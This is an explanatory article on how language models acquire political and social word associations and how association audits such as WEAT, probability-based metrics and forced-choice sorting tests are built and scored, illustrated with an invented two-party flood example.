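# Political and social associations in language models: whether developers can control them, and what word-association audits show

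## What an association is and how a model learns one

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These models learn links between words, and between the people and things the words stand for, from the text developers train them on. They may link nurse with hospital, Paris with France, or a political party with thrift or corruption. An association is a model's tendency to link one word, group or event with another word or idea more strongly than with the alternatives. Most associations are uncontroversial, but people disagree about which political and social ones are fair and who put them there.

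In an invented example, a tester gives a chatbot a shuffled list of adjectives and asks it to write one of two party names beside each. In 100 runs, the chatbot assigns "corrupt" to the Harbour Party 71 times and to the Meadow Party 29 times. Some readers conclude that the developer deliberately biased the model against Harbour. Others think the model picked up the link, without anyone intending it, from newspapers that had run stories about a Harbour minister's expenses for two years. Readers also disagree about whether the developer should do something about it. A Harbour voter wants the link removed. A Meadow voter replies that the minister did cheat on expenses, and that removing the link would be a political act too. The figure of 71 is compatible with all of these views, so it helps to know how a model comes to produce such a result.

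### From text to association

Developers build a language model in stages. By far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The program repeats this across the whole collection. People choose the text, but nobody enters facts or opinions directly at this stage.

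Post-training then shapes how the model answers through further training on chosen examples, ratings or rewards. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) puts the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, for example, a model whose makers publish its training data, at about four terabytes. The example conversations for the first step of post-training fill three gigabytes, and the comparisons of better and worse answers for the next step fill less than one. The system prompt comes last and contains the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. It adds text for the model to continue from but doesn't change the model itself.

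Prediction breeds associations because links make for better guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Harbour" turns up in 1 of every 100 passages and "corrupt" in 1 of every 500. If the words had nothing to do with each other, they would meet in 1 passage out of 50,000. In fact they meet in 3. A model that raises the probability of "corrupt" near "Harbour" will predict this text better than a model that does not. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the ratio between actual and expected meetings, so that unrelated words score zero:

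log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the chance that both words occur in the same stretch of text, and P(a) and P(b) are the chances that each word occurs at all.

Older programs such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn from co-occurrence alone. They give every word an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the result that these lists amount to a compressed copy of the table of such ratios for all pairs of words. From this they derive that the months of the year should lie on a circle, and they find the circle both in word embeddings and inside large language models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*,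 did something similar for the relation "is a kind of". "Tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism", and such differences in co-occurrence predict much of how Gemma 2B, a small Google model, arranges its words for living things. According to work reviewed in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), models that predict the next token develop similar internal representations for passages with similar likely continuations.

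A model can associate two words that never appear in the same sentence. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained two month names, and the circle of months still appeared in embeddings of moderate size, because the time of year also affects how often many other words appear together. The study did not test political parties, and the calendar is more regular than politics. But if the same mechanism applies, a model could place Harbour near "corrupt" even if no sentence contained both, because each appears near "inquiry", "donor" and "resigned".

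Counts of how often words occur together only partly explain how a model learns associations. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tracked models as they learned from child-directed speech to connect spoken words with descriptions of the surroundings. Co-occurrence explained the models' early progress but less of their later progress.

### In the text, in the model, in the answers

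People use "association" for three different measurements. In the training text, it is how much more often "corrupt" appears with "Harbour" than with "Meadow". Inside the model, it is how close two embeddings are, or how probable "corrupt" is after "The Harbour Party is". In the model's answers, it is what a user reads, such as the 71 out of 100.

The political leaning of a model's answers often matches that of its training text. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of training documents and found left-leaning ones 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the collection. They then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with those of the models trained on them. The correlation averaged 0.88, and most models showed it before post-training. That is high, but it rests on eight points per model, and they stress that it does not show that changing the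 text would change the model. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) also cites work in which political perspective corresponds to roughly straight directions in the space of a model's internal numbers.

Yet an association can appear at one level and not at another. In English text, the verb "cause" tends to appear with words for bad things (damage, illness), and "provide" with words for good things. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate the pleasantness of eight such words, four of each sort, and found no significant difference. When the same models had to pair these words with a list of clearly good and bad terms, they disproportionately paired the bad terms with words like "cause". The association found in text therefore appeared in the pairings but not in the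 ratings, though a comparison of eight words could easily miss a modest difference.

The same study shows how much a setting can change a model's answers. Apsel and Jones scored fifteen social stereotypes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotype. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. (Newer models have since replaced all three.) By contrast, reasoning had no reliable effect on the pairings for "cause" and "provide" in any model. Apsel and Jones tentatively suggest that post-training had discouraged some models from voicing social stereotypes, and that reasoning gives this training more opportunity to affect the answer. If they are right, a model may still have the association even when its answer doesn't show it.

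A chatbot also gives different people different answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the 2026 midterms, first with the memory of earlier chats switched on and then with it off. With memory on, answers leaned about a tenth of a standard deviation further towards the user's own side. According to the preliminary analysis, this shift came mostly from emphasis; 2 of 576 answers gave outright voting advice.

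### What an association is not

A model learns true, prejudiced and harmless associations in the same way, so an association is not the same as knowledge. The classic demonstration, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), examined GloVe embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of web text, using a method modelled on psychology's implicit association test. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American ones. The closeness of fifty job titles to words for women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in US labour statistics. Nothing in the embeddings marks the flower association as harmless, the name association as prejudiced or the job association as factual.

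Text is an uneven record of the world. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) observes that people write about heads more than about kidneys, though kidneys are no less common. A strong association can also keep a model from using what it knows. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models repeated their answer to the question without "not", which in this example is "Madrid". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the insides of models that make such mistakes and found parts that handle the "not" correctly, but later layers then make a shortcut answer the top prediction again.

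Testers find it hard to separate knowing that a stereotype exists from reproducing it. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had models choose one of five groups to fill a role labeled "stereotyped-region expert". In debates about terrorism in widely spoken languages, all four models chose Arabs more than 89% of the time, compared with 20% if the choices were spread evenly. One could object that a model given this label is practically being asked for the stereotype. The paper replies that the models also invented culturally specific justifications, and that the chosen group shifted with the language of the prompt. Both points are fair, but a test with neutral labels would answer the objection better, and the paper leaves that for later.

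A stance is the position a model takes or argues for on a political question. A chatbot may link Harbour with "corrupt" and still decline to argue that Harbour is corrupt. Ceron and colleagues measure stance by how consistently a model supports or opposes a policy. They avoid the word "bias" because many readers take it to mean something that needs correcting.

Unequal treatment is handling two people or cases differently although they are alike in every respect that ought to matter. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues gave an early example from Google Translate, which turned two Turkish sentences with the same genderless pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Accurate associations can also lead to unequal treatment. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can tell people's political side from conversations that are not explicitly political.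 Making that inference is not in itself unequal treatment, but describing the same tax bill differently to each side would be.

### A group, an event and an idea

Some invented cases illustrate these distinctions. In the first, a model gives "crime" a higher probability after "immigrants" than after "residents", which is an association. Whether immigrants commit more crime is a statistical question, and the answer varies by country and offence. That many people believe they do is a fact about opinion, which a model needs in order to explain a campaign poster that appeals to this belief. An argument for closing the border would be a stance. If a model screened two rental applications that were identical except for the applicant's country of birth, and recommended a police check only for the applicant born abroad, that would be unequal treatment.

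An association measured across a collection of text also doesn't show who wrote what. Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *POLAR* that a collection can link "immigrants" strongly to "crime" on average while some of its authors write neutrally and others use slurs repeatedly. The average describes neither group, and an embedding trained on the whole web averages over everyone who wrote there.

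The name given to an event already carries associations. If a crowd blocks a street, breaks eleven shop windows and goes home after fourteen arrests, calling this a "riot" suggests looting, while "protest" suggests placards and a cause. The broken windows and arrests don't determine which word is right, although a legal definition might. A model can learn which newspapers use which word without siding with either. It would be taking a stance if it condemned or defended the crowd. A tester can check for unequal treatment by changing the crowd's cause and keeping every other detail the same. If the model's word changes with the cause, the model treats the sides unequally. If it writes "riot" both times, it treats them equally, though some readers may find the word harsh.

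The link between tax and theft isn't based on crime figures. A model that completes "taxation is" with "theft" has at least learned a slogan. Opponents quote the slogan to refute it, and every refutation puts the two words together again. Harald Korneliussen made this point about men and programming in a comment on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, the blog post that presented the 2016 study. He said that a text ranting about the link would probably strengthen it. No measurement of the world can show how strong the link between tax and theft ought to be, so anyone who calls it too strong has to name some other standard. A model takes a stance only when it endorses or rejects the slogan, and it treats the two sides unequally if it writes a fluent essay for one and a grudging essay for the other.

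### Why a model cannot do without associations

A model with no associations would be useless, because it would have to guess each word from how common the word is, whatever came before, and could not continue "the capital of France is". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues went further and wrote that "bias is meaning". The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected, in the comments at Princeton CITP, that "male" is not part of the meaning of "doctor", however well the two correlate. Joanna Bryson, a co-author of the study, answered that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use, but granted that equating all bias with meaning may go too far. The 2017 version in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped "necessarily" from the title.

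Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that a link between jobs and gender does harm when a program uses it to judge applicants, but that a historian needs the same link to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. The sensible debate is over which associations a model should have, how strong they should be and where they should appear.

For the Harbour Party, three questions remain. Can a test measure the association, so that the 71 reflects something stable in the model and not the wording of the list? Can the developer weaken the link to "corrupt" without shifting other links that nobody was checking? And if the developer does change the association, can an outsider tell whether the change is a correction or a tilt? A correction aims to move the association towards a baseline, a stated standard for how strong it should be that applies to all parties alike. A tilt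 favours one party in a way that the baseline, evenly applied, does not justify.

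## How association probes are built and scored

The figure of 71 comes from an association probe, a test that puts a number on one association. To judge whether a model is biased, testers run a set of probes, called a word-association audit. Each probe needs target words, which stand for the groups or events being compared (here the names of the two parties), and attribute words, which stand for the ideas a model might link to them ("corrupt", "honest"). It also needs something to measure and a rule that turns the measurements into a score. Researchers have measured reaction times, distances, probabilities and plain answers, and a score of 0.5 means something different in each case.

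### Reaction times in people

Most later probes descend from a test for people. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the implicit association test, which times how fast someone sorts words with two keys. In the first experiment, 32 students at the University of Washington sorted the names of flowers and insects, along with pleasant words such as "gift" and unpleasant ones such as "poison". The test has five steps:

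1. Flowers go to the left key and insects to the right.
2. Pleasant words go to the left key and unpleasant words to the right.
3. The two tasks alternate, so the left key takes flowers and pleasant words, and the right key takes insects and unpleasant words.
4. Flowers and insects swap keys.
5. The tasks alternate again, so the left key now takes insects and pleasant words.

Most people are slower at step 5 than at step 3. The score is the average time in the awkward combination minus the average time in the natural one, which was about 167 milliseconds for flowers and insects. To get an effect size, written d, the researchers divided the average difference by its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varied from student to student. Flowers and insects gave a d of 1.35, calculated on the logarithms of the times. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

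The score is a comparison, so a student who loves flowers can get the same score as one who can't stand insects. It also depends on the order in which students meet the two combinations. Over this test and a similar one with musical instruments and weapons, the average difference was 223 milliseconds for the half of the students who met the natural combination first and 129 for the half who met the awkward one first. The effect sizes were 2.30 and 0.78, although both groups saw the same words.

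In a second experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames. Each group was faster when its own surnames shared a key with the pleasant words, so the score reflects the person taking the test as well as the words. Greenwald and colleagues hoped the method would detect attitudes people prefer not to express, and psychologists still argue about how well it does. Researchers apply the method to chatbots with the same hope, because developers train chatbots to avoid giving offence.

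### Distances between embeddings

An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured closeness instead. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a target word w and two lists of attribute words, A and B, the test computes a differential score:

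s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to list A. The test then compares two lists of target words, X and Y:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

Suppose X contains the party name "Harbour" and its leader's surname, "Finch", while Y contains the party name "Meadow" and its leader's surname, "Reed". List A contains words for corruption and list B words for honesty. In this invented example, the words in X score 0.10 and 0.06, and the words in Y score 0.02 and −0.02. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.045, so d is about 1.8.

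The effect size d measures the gap between the two sets of words relative to the spread of their scores, so even a tiny gap can produce a d of 1.8, which is very large by the conventions of psychology. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.8. The highest possible value is 2. If both Harbour words scored 0.10 and both Meadow words 0.02, for example, every word would lie 0.04 from the midpoint, so the standard deviation would be 0.04 and d would be 0.08 divided by 0.04, or 2.

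The human test has no such ceiling, as the 2.30 shows, because its standard deviation is calculated across people, whereas WEAT's is calculated across words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing scores from the two tests. Flowers and insects scored 1.50 in embeddings and 1.35 among students, but this doesn't show that the preference for flowers is stronger in web text than among students.

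*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) notes that a large d may also be an artefact of how the word arrows happen to lie in the space, which is why WEAT comes with a permutation test. The tester shuffles the target words into two new groups of the same size, recomputes the gap, and repeats this for many or all possible groupings. If few of them produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. Four words allow only six groupings, so even the perfect separation above would have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. With eight words on each side, there are 12,870 groupings. The permutation test doesn't fix every problem with WEAT. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises taking WEAT results "with a grain of salt" and cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

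The choice of words also affects the score. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took first names from a field experiment on hiring and tested them against two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. With the 25 words per side from the 1998 study, European American names were closer to the pleasant words with an effect size of 1.50. With a newer list of eight words per side, the effect size was 1.28. Both results are in the same direction, but someone comparing two embeddings could mistake a difference of that size for a difference in bias.

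### Probabilities of the next word

WEAT suits older programs that store one fixed embedding for each word. In a large language model, a word's internal representation changes with the words before it. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, work with the model's predictions instead. Their Relative Probability Association Metric puts a target word into a template, a fixed piece of text with a gap:

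These words are associated: [target] and

The model then gives each attribute word v a score z(v, t) for how well it would continue the text after the target t. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

p(v, t) = exp z(v, t) / sum of exp z(u, t) over every attribute word u in both lists

The rest of the calculation follows WEAT, with these shares in place of cosines. The differential score s(t, A, B) is the average share for words in A minus the average share for words in B, and the formula for d is unchanged.

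In an invented example, a model gives "corrupt" a probability of 0.0006 and "honest" 0.0002 after "Harbour and". Both probabilities are ten times smaller after "Meadow and", because the model gives more probability to other kinds of words there, such as "pasture". By raw probability, "corrupt" is ten times as likely after Harbour as after Meadow. Dividing each probability by the total for the list removes this difference, giving "corrupt" 0.75 and "honest" 0.25 for both parties.

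The division greatly affects how well the scores match human ratings. Hodel and colleagues used the method to score the pleasantness of 399 words with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and compared the scores with college students' ratings from a study published in 1986. The correlation was 0.79 with the template above and 0.85 with a second, longer one. Without the division, the correlations were −0.37 and 0.02.

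The researchers also ran the ten original WEAT comparisons on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. All ten came out in the expected direction on all three models. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for the method, because the researchers had developed their templates by trying variants on GPT-2 and checking them against these comparisons and against human ratings. The two Mistral models are a fairer test, though both were already old by 2026.

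Earlier measures of this kind had been poor predictors of what models write, so Hodel and colleagues also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the 399 words for pleasantness from one to five. It gave usable answers for 398, and these ratings correlated strongly (0.73) with the scores computed from the model's probabilities. They correlated even more strongly (0.89) with the students' ratings from 1986, so the students' ratings predicted the model's ratings better than the probability scores did.

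The 0.73 is also limited as evidence because the words were mostly not about social groups and none of the tests dealt with parties. In addition, the pleasant and unpleasant attribute words come from the 1998 study, which took them from the same 1986 ratings, so some of the words the method had to score were probably also attribute words.

### Sorting a list of words

Hodel and colleagues' method requires a model's probabilities, which companies don't always disclose. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the LLM Word Association Test, which requires only the model's answers. Testers give the model a shuffled list of words and two options, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and tell it to write one option after each word. This format is called a forced choice because the model must pick one option and may not answer "neither"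 or "it depends". Critics doubt that such picks reveal much about ordinary answers.

In one published example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after fourteen school subjects. It gave "girl" to English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry. It gave "boy" to physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history. So "girl" received five of the seven arts and humanities subjects, and "boy" received five of the seven sciences:

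5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

The scale runs from −1, for sorting that perfectly reverses the stereotype, to 1, for sorting that perfectly follows it. Random sorting averages 0. Bai and colleagues describe this result as GPT-4 being 250% more likely to associate science with boys than with girls. Five is 2.5 times two, so the correct figure is 150%.

There is a larger discrepancy in the scoring. The worked example in the article has Julia receiving three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. This divides by the number of words in each category. The formula printed beside it divides by the number of words that each name received:

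| | Wedding words | Office words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Julia received four words, three of them about weddings, and Ben received ten, six of them about the office. The printed formula therefore gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

The two versions can be written as fractions with the same numerator, 3 × 6 − 1 × 4 = 14. The worked example divides this by 7 × 7 = 49, and the printed formula divides it by 4 × 10 = 40. When the two categories are equally long, the versions agree on the direction of a bias, and the printed formula gives a score at least as far from zero. The two scores are equal when each name receives half the words, as with the school subjects.

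The worked example's method and the printed formula give different scores when a model favours one name. If Julia receives a single wedding word and Ben receives all the other words, the method gives 0.14 and the formula gives 0.54. If Ben receives all fourteen words, the method gives 0 and the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Anyone repeating the study would need to check its published code to see which version produced the scores.

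Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all now outdated, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several sizes of Llama 2. The study found significant stereotyping for 19 of the 21; the exceptions were links between negative words and names of Asian or Hispanic origin. Scores were highest for race, and larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", which gave it the maximum score of 1. Yet on a standard benchmark of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information 98% of the time.

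Across all 33,600 prompts, the average score was above zero with a t value of 76, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the t value grows with the number of prompts. Dividing it by the square root of 33,600 puts the average about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, so the bias was clear overall but varied widely from prompt to prompt.

The researchers also checked whether sorting and embeddings measure the same thing. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4's embeddings, so they used two separate embedding models from the company instead. For individual prompts, the two kinds of score correlated at only 0.36, so a tester can't safely infer one from the other. The correlation rose to 0.72 when the researchers averaged the prompts for each stereotype. The sorting scores were also more closely related than the embedding scores to the choices GPT-4 made in small decision tasks.

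### Networks of free associations

In a free-association test, the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from the tester's, as it does in a sorting test. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) starts from a large psychology project in which people read a cue word and wrote down the first three words that came to mind. The project covers about 12,000 cues, with 100 repetitions of each. A matching dataset contains responses to the same cues from three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, so the researchers can score people and models in the same way.

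The researchers turned each collection into a network. If "dog" prompted the answer "cat" 20 times, a link of strength 20 joined the two words. They removed links that came up only once. To measure what a word was associated with, they gave it some "activation" and let it spread. At each step, a word kept half of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. After a fixed number of steps, the amount that reached another word showed how closely the two were connected, even if neither was ever given as an answer to the other.

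The political test started activation once from "democrat" and once from "republican", then compared how much reached words for eight emotions, using nearly 1,000 words per emotion from a dictionary based on human judgments. In the human data, words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness were closer to "republican", and words for trust were closer to "democrat". Mistral matched the human data on the four negative emotions, while in Llama 3 they were closer to "democrat". Haiku was nearly neutral, with a significant difference only for fear, which was closer to "republican". In all three models, unlike in the human data, trust was closer to "republican".

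These results depend on how the researchers rescale the numbers before comparing them, which they do because words with many links collect activation wherever it starts. One common method divides each number by the sum of its column and then of its row (the L1 norm). Another divides by the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). Both methods gave similar patterns for gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but not for the parties. With the L2 norm, all eight emotions in a given network were closer to the same party. In the human network that party was "republican", even for joy and trust.

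Abramski and colleagues found this odd, because a well-known theory of emotions treats joy and sadness as opposites, and they chose the L1 norm because its results fitted the theory better. They are open about this, but their expectation about the answer helped to select the method. The L1 results don't fully fit the theory either, since all eight emotions in Mistral's network still pointed to "republican", though not all of the differences were significant. Perhaps one party's name is closer to emotional words of every kind, which would reflect attention more than sympathy. Until someone settles which norm is right, the party results are best read as an illustration of the method.

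### Searching without a list

All these tests can miss an association that nobody thought to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gave caste as an example, since an American expert might never check whether an embedding is biased against certain Indian surnames. The paper presented a program that takes a list of names and generates WEAT-style tests automatically. Crowd workers reviewed its results for three public embeddings, and most of the biases matched stereotypes that people recognised.

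Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, search in stories. They had small open models write up to ten sentences about one or two characters of a stated gender, race or religion in one of 87 places, such as a school. For gender alone, each version of the two-character prompt produced 8,700 stories. A larger model then listed the main traits of each character, and another program merged traits that meant nearly the same. For a trait Y and a group A, the score is

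S(Y, A) = (number of A's characters with the trait − the lowest such number among the other groups) / number of A's characters

A trait counts as an association if its score is above zero, a chi-squared test finds it unevenly spread across the groups at the 5% significance level, and it isn't true by definition, as "female" is of women. The associations found this way include familiar stereotypes and some less expected links, such as Black characters with entrepreneurship.

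The score subtracts only the lowest group's count, so a trait can score high for more than one group. This makes the score easy to misread, because Pan and colleagues describe a high value as a sign that a trait is much more frequent in one group than in any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nostalgic" describes 40 of 1,000 White characters, 30 of 1,000 Asian ones and 10 of 1,000 in each of two other groups. White characters score 0.03 and Asian ones 0.02, so the trait counts as distinctive of both. In the published results, "nostalgic" is among the strongest associations for both groups in arts and leisure settings.

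The 5% threshold will also let some traits through by chance, because the method searches thousands of them. Although the tester no longer chooses the attribute words, the prompt still affects the result. With the plain two-character prompt, the method found 277 associations for women and 167 for men. When the prompt asked for stories about difficulties and conflict, it found 524 for women and 329 for men. A count of associations is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt used to produce it.

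### A small probe for two parties and a flood

This probe and its results are invented. A river floods the town of Millbridge while the Harbour Party is in government. A tester wants to know whether a chatbot links Harbour with blame more than it does the Meadow Party. She picks four words for blame (negligent, delay, excuses, failure) and four for credit (rescue, prompt, repair, relief), shuffles them, mentions the flood and asks the chatbot to write "Harbour" or "Meadow" after each word. The chatbot writes "Harbour" after three of the four blame words and "Meadow" after three of the four credit words. The score is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 0.5, and a positive score means the chatbot links Harbour with blame.

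She first questions the target words, because a harbour is also a place with water and storms, and a meadow is a place with flowers. When she replaces the parties with their leaders, Finch and Reed, the score drops to 0. The first result may have had more to do with landscape than with politics. But using the leaders' names also changes what is being measured, because voters can dislike a party and admire its leader, and a model can learn both. Audits of real models often use politicians' names. The choice of target words also mattered in the study by Bai and colleagues, where links to negative words were strong when the targets were "black" and "white", and weaker with names of African origin. "Black" and "white" are also colours, an ambiguity that Abramski and colleagues warn about.

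Next she tries attribute words that all describe things governments do, since only a government can delay a repair or carry one out. She again uses four words per side, with "delay" and "neglect" on one side and "repair" and "compensate" on the other. The chatbot gives all eight to Harbour. The score by category is 4/4 + 0/4 − 1 = 0, and the formula that divides by name is undefined because the other name received no words. This chatbot links Harbour with everything about the flood, good and bad, because Harbour was in office. If she used "corrupt" and "greedy" instead, she would be measuring the party's general reputation, and the flood would hardly affect the result.

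To find out whether the flood affects the score, she needs a second template that leaves it out. If her first list still scores 0.5, the flood made no difference, and the chatbot would probably have sorted the words this way on any subject. A different template can also change whose opinion the probe measures. Completing "After the flood, angry residents called the Harbour Party" means predicting what angry residents would say, so a well-informed model should choose something rude whichever party was in power.

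Even templates that seem to mean the same thing can rank models differently. Hodel and colleagues compared their two templates on human ratings of how related pairs of words are. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the shorter template matched the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.67. On GPT-2, the longer one did, with 0.74 against 0.57. A tester who used only the shorter template would therefore conclude that Mistral-7B-Instruct is much closer to people than GPT-2, when the longer template puts GPT-2 slightly ahead.

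Some models may favour whichever option comes first, so the tester should put "Harbour" first in half of her prompts and "Meadow" first in the rest. Bai and colleagues randomised the order of both the options and the words. Averaging over such orders is sensible, because the order is not part of what she wants to measure. Averaging over different target words or attribute words is riskier, since the mean of a party's score and its leader's score does not measure the model's associations with either one.

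It also matters whether the party or the attribute comes first. Suppose 800 newspaper passages about the flood mention Harbour and 200 mention Meadow, and that "negligent" appears in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. A model that has learned these frequencies will give "negligent" a probability of 10% after either party. But if the probe starts with "negligent" and the model has to fill in the party, it will give Harbour a probability of 80%. Hodel and colleagues measured each pair of related words in both orders and took the average, which makes sense for a relation with no direction. For the parties, however, putting the party first measures how often the papers call each party negligent, while putting "negligent" first measures which party they usually mean when they use the word.

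The chatbot that assigned "corrupt" to Harbour 71 times out of 100 also received the adjective first and then chose the party. It might have picked Harbour because newspapers write about Harbour more. The tester can check this with the other adjectives. If the chatbot also assigned "honest" to Harbour 71 times and to Meadow 29 times, the score is 0.71 + 0.29 − 1 = 0.

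## What an association score shows and what it does not

Testers rarely stop at the number. If a chatbot assigns "corrupt" to the Harbour Party in 71 of 100 runs, the usual argument gets from the score to the developer in four steps:

1. The score differs from what a model with no preference would produce.
2. So the model holds the association.
3. So the association affects the model's ordinary answers.
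4. So the developer is responsible.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones are sound.

### Telling a score from chance

A model that picked parties at random would write "Harbour" about 50 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The figure of 71 is more than four standard deviations above that, so luck is a poor explanation. But all 100 runs used the same wording, so they are weak evidence of what another wording would produce.

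The result is also less impressive if the tester tried many probes and published only this one. Suppose she has five pairs of target words, ten lists of attribute words and four templates, which make 200 probes, and that the model has no preference on any of them. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm once in 20 probes on average, so she should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms.

If an audit runs 200 probes at the 5% significance level on a model that favours neither party, about ten will be false alarms, with about five against Harbour and five against Meadow. Two campaigners could test the same model and each publish five "significant" findings of bias against their own party. If the probes are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. Probes that share words are not independent, so their false alarms tend to cluster, but the average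 is still ten.

The tester can divide the threshold by the number of probes, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but she will miss more real but weak associations. She can also repeat the ten significant probes with fresh prompts. If all ten are false alarms, each has a 2.5% chance of coming out significant again in the same direction, so on average only 0.25 of them will. Readers can't make either adjustment unless she tells them how many probes she ran.

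Choosing the words after seeing the results is harder to detect. In an invented case, a model has no general preference but consistently assigns each of 24 words to a party, more or less arbitrarily. Six of the twelve blame words go to Harbour and six of the twelve credit words go to Meadow. If the tester keeps only four blame words that went to Harbour and four credit words that went to Meadow, the score is 4/4 + 4/4 − 1 = 1, the maximum. She can do this without meaning to cheat, by dropping the words that "didn't work" in a trial run. Repeating the probe with the same eight words will reproduce the score, but new words would bring it back to about zero.

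To test whether reasoning lowers bias, Apsel and Jones used only the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the study by Bai and colleagues. That selection is fair for comparing the same models with and without reasoning. But the average scores describe only topics on which earlier models had already done badly, so a reader shouldn't take them for averages over all stereotypes.

A score can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave seven models a sorting test about a Dutch street language. The open model Qwen3-30B scored 0.05, meaning it put about 52.5% of the words on the stereotypical side and 47.5% on the other. The p-value was still below 0.001 because the researchers pooled well over a thousand answers, including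 five runs of every prompt.

### A task that invites sorting

The Dutch study matters more for the claim that a model holds an association. Straattaal developed in the multicultural cities of the western Netherlands and mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan heritage languages, Papiamento and English. "Doekoe", for example, means money. The study gave a model Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. It had to write one of two names after each word, one typical of people with a migration background and one typical of people without.

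Oldenhof and colleagues also gave a short version of this test to 40 native Dutch speakers. Each person sorted six Straattaal words and six standard ones four times, using male names and female names, each with and without labels naming the two kinds of Dutch and the two groups. The average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, the sorting was fully stereotypical, with every Straattaal word assigned to the migrant name and every standard word to the other.

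An average of 0.84 means that about 92% of the words went the stereotypical way. If people had judged each word separately with that probability, all twelve would have gone that way in 37% of the tests (0.92 to the power of 12), or about 59 out of 160, far fewer than the 100 that did. Some of the gap could arise because some people were surer than others, but the researchers think many participants recognised two kinds of words and applied one rule to the whole list. The labels made no difference to people's scores, which fits this explanation, since someone who has worked out the categories doesn't need to read their names.

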